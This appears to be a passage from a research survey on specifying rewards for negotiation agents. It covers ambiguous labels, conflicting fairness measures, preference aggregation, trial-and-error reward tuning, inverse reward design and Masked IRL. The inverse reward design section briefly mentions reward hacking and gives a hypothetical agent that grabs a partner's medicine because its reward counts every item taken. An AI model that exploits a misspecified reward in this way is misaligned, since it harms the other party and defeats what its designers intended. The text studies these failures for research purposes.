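The table lists each player's offers in order, given as what that player asks to keep. Alice accepts Bob's last offer in the third negotiation, and Bob accepts Alice's last offer in the others.

| | Alice's offers | Bob's offers | Points, Alice–Bob | Fewer points? | Concedes more often? | Never repeats? |
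|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hat and 3 balls; hat and 1 ball; 3 balls | Hat and book, twice | 3–10 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | Hat and 3 balls; book and 3 balls | Hat and book | 3–7 | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | Hat and 3 balls, twice | Hat and book; book | 10–3 | no | no | no |
| 4 | Hat and 3 balls; hat and 2 balls; hat and 1 ball | Hat and book, twice | 8–3 | no | yes | yes |

If the user labels the first two negotiations "Yes" and the third "No", all three rules fit these labels, but they would train quite different agents. One would try to end up with fewer points, another would open with a large demand and lower it in small steps, and the last would merely vary its offers.

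The rules disagree about the fourth negotiation, in which Alice gives up two balls that Bob doesn't want and keeps the hat. If the user answers "No", only the rule about points remains. If the user answers "Yes", the other two remain, and separating them takes another example, such as one in which Alice repeats her opening demand once and then concedes twice while Bob stands firm.

A yes-or-no label is guaranteed to eliminate at most half of the remaining rules. Telling 20 rules apart therefore takes at least five examples, and usually more unless someone chooses them carefully. As with comparisons, examples help little if the same features always occur together. A written reason such as "she came down twice" would point to concessions, while "she was reasonable" fits all three rules.

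### People who mean different things by the same word

More examples can clarify what one person means, but another person may mean something else. Several standard formulas express some idea of fairness or welfare, and they can favour different outcomes. Suppose two parties can choose between deals worth 12–2, 9–4 and 5–5. Maximising the total selects the first deal, maximising the product selects the second, and maximising the smaller payoff selects the third.

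| Deal | Sum of the points | Lower of the two | Product of the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–2 | 14 | 2 | 24 |
| 9–4 | 13 | 4 | 36 |
| 5–5 | 10 | 5 | 25 |

Among the outcomes 12–2, 9–4 and 5–5 for two parties, total welfare is highest at 12–2. Under Rawlsian fairness, which favours the outcome that is best for the worse-off party, 5–5 is best. Nash welfare, which multiplies the parties' results, is highest at 9–4. Alamdari and colleagues call the definition of fairness an open-ended choice with normative and political implications. A more accurate judge would not resolve the disagreement between these measures, because all three calculations are correct.

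None of the negotiation experiments measured how often people, within or across cultures, disagree about what counts as "fair" or "compromising". Annotators in PERSONAJUDGE disagreed with the majority about one time in five, but they were judging helpfulness and harmlessness, and people may disagree more or less often about social words.

Averaging people's judgements can produce a standard that none of them holds. In Kwon and colleagues' Ultimatum Game, one imaginary user rejected offers below 30% of the sum and another rejected offers below 60%. An agent that used the average limit, 45%, would refuse 40%, which the first user would accept, and accept 50%, which the second would refuse.

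Preference training may not produce even this kind of middle position. If 60% of raters prefer deal A to deal B, the Bradley-Terry model gives A a reward that is higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. An agent that maximises the reward will choose A every time, so the other 40% of raters will never get the deal they prefer.

The raters may also disagree in a way that leaves no winner. Suppose one ranks three negotiations A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The best-fitting rewards are equal for all three negotiations, although every rater had a clear favourite.

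Training a separate agent for each person avoids averaging across people. But a negotiation also affects the other side. If an agent, Alice, negotiates with Bob, he may disagree with Alice's user about whether Alice compromised.

### Rewards tuned to one agent

Designers usually adjust a reward after watching how the agent behaves. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that all eight research teams that described their process had tuned their rewards by trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues studied the consequences in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023).

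The experiment used a small simulated world called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner of a grid and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. The designer sets a reward for each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

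Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 sets of rewards with Q-learning, training ten agents on each set. They ranked the sets by how well the agents did on the true score, then changed the discount rate or the learning rate and ranked them again. The correlation between rankings was only 0.04 to 0.12, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. One set led to about 94,000 steps without hunger over all of training with a discount rate of 0.8, but about 13,000 with a rate of 0.99. The rankings also differed greatly between learning algorithms, with correlations from −0.08 to 0.25 across 107 sets of rewards.

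They then gave 30 people with experience in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, an hour to train the best agent they could. Participants chose the rewards, the algorithm and its settings, and tried about four sets of rewards on average. The results showed two separate problems.

- Sixteen of the 30 (53%) submitted rewards that failed to express the task in every layout of the grid. Most of the rewards worked when food and water were close together, but many failed when they were in opposite corners.
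- Of the 22 participants who had tried several sets of rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted. At least one set they had tried and not submitted did much better with one of three standard algorithms.

The 68% is less worrying for someone who needs only one working agent, because the test replaced each participant's own algorithm and settings with standard ones. A reward could work well in its original set-up and still count as overfitted. The 53% is more serious because it concerns the behaviour that the reward makes optimal. Both figures come from one simple task, and the first 12 participants worked on a larger grid than the rest.

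Most participants (83%) ranked the four conditions from best to worst and assigned rewards accordingly, without working out how they would accumulate. One gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. The best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and keep drinking, which earns 0.3 at almost every step, even though the order looks sensible. Rewarding every pleasant reply in a conversation carries the same risk, as with Wang and colleagues' per-turn rewards.

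In Hungry Thirsty, the researchers could detect such errors by counting the steps without hunger, but there is no such count for "considerate". A designer who stops adjusting the reward once the agent seems considerate has tested only one combination of reward, model and settings. Other settings can change the behaviour, as the learning rate did for Tabacof and Joglekar's sellers.

A designer can also compare the reward directly with a person's preferences. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a measure of how closely the way a reward function ranks patterns of behaviour matches a person's ranking. This could expose a badly chosen number in the reward without relying on how one agent happened to learn. But the measure may be unreliable if the person's stated preferences do not reflect what they believe, and someone still has to decide whose preferences to use.

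### Treating the reward as evidence

One response to these gaps is to assume the person has left things out and try to infer them. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a designer's reward function as evidence of what the designer wants, interpreted in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

Suppose a designer has tuned a reward for negotiations over books, hats and balls, and a later pool also contains Bob's medicine. If the reward happens to give Alice points for every item she takes, an ordinary agent will try to take the medicine. An agent using inverse reward design would consider which true objectives could have led the designer to write that reward for the original pools. Some of those objectives would allow Alice to take the medicine, but under others taking it would be very bad, so a cautious agent leaves it alone.

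Experiments by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that this approach can reduce harmful side effects and reward hacking in new situations. Results from Booth and colleagues support its premise, since 25 of their 30 participants wrote rewards that worked in easy layouts but only 14 wrote rewards that worked in every layout. Their results also point to a difficulty with the inference, which requires an assumption about how people choose rewards. An agent that assumes designers think about accumulated reward will misread those who simply rank conditions from best to worst.

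A cautious agent that avoids everything unfamiliar may also turn down good deals in a negotiation. Inferring one designer's objective more accurately does not resolve a disagreement between people, and it does not help with Bob and Carol if the inferred objective is still a reward on the current state and action.

### Asking about the cases that matter

An agent could also ask the designer for more information. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* describes a 2021 method for choosing new situations in which to consult the designer about the reward. In driving simulations, it led to better rewards than choosing situations at random or by how difficult they looked. Some of the most useful situations looked easy. In one, the simulated car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other vehicles. The designer in these tests was also simulated and always answered according to a fixed true reward, so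 the results do not show how well the method works with people who are unsure what they want.

For a negotiator, a language model could put the question in words before training begins. It might describe the fourth negotiation in the table and ask, "Alice gave up two balls Bob didn't want and kept the hat. Was that compromising?" The user can answer in a few seconds, and either answer eliminates at least one of the three rules. Another question, such as whether Alice should treat all her partners alike, could reveal a preference the user had not thought to mention.

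The answers help most when the user has a clear preference but hasn't expressed it. Someone who has never thought about unwanted balls may make up an answer, and a differently worded question might produce a different one. The agent also has to ask the right question. If several users answer differently, their answers won't settle whose preference it should follow. A user who wants equal treatment will still need a reward with memory.

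### Combining an instruction with a demonstration

An instruction and a demonstration can each supply what the other lacks. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) trained a reward model for a robot arm that carries a mug past a table, a laptop and a person. If the arm curves around the laptop in a demonstration, that might mean the user wants it to avoid the laptop, stay near the person or follow a curved path. The instruction "Stay away" does not specify what to avoid. Together, the demonstration and the instruction suggest that the arm should stay away from the laptop.

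The method builds on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which looks for a reward that would explain a person's demonstrations. It works in three steps:

1. GPT-5 compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and rewrites the instruction to explain the difference.
2. GPT-4o reads the clarified instruction and marks which of the 19 numbers in the robot's state are relevant, such as the position of the laptop. These marks form the "mask".
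3. The reward model learns to explain the demonstrations, with a penalty if its reward changes when random noise alters a number marked as irrelevant.

The penalty makes the model less likely to rely on a coincidence in the demonstrations. A similar penalty could stop a reward model for negotiation from responding to message length when the user asked for real sacrifices.

With clear instructions, the method needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than an earlier one that used language without a mask. When instructions were ambiguous, GPT-5 recovered the intended meaning 76.4% of the time. On preferences not used in training, the full method was 21.4% better at picking the preferred of two movements than the earlier method was with the ambiguous instructions. This comparison somewhat favours the full method, because the researchers ran the clarification five times and trained on the most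 accurate set of results, which a real user would not know how to identify.

Hwang and colleagues also tested only a simple kind of ambiguity. They removed either the object or the relation from an instruction, leaving "Stay close" or "Table", and tested preferences about only one distance at a time. Restoring the missing words made the instruction clear, and the state already contained the positions needed to calculate the distance. Two users who mean different things by "Stay away" can get different rewards if their demonstrations differ. But "be considerate" has no missing object to fill in, and the agent may not observe what matters to the user, such as whether Bob felt pressured. The learned reward also depends only on the instruction and the current state, so it could not express equal treatment of Bob and Carol unless someone added their history to its inputs.
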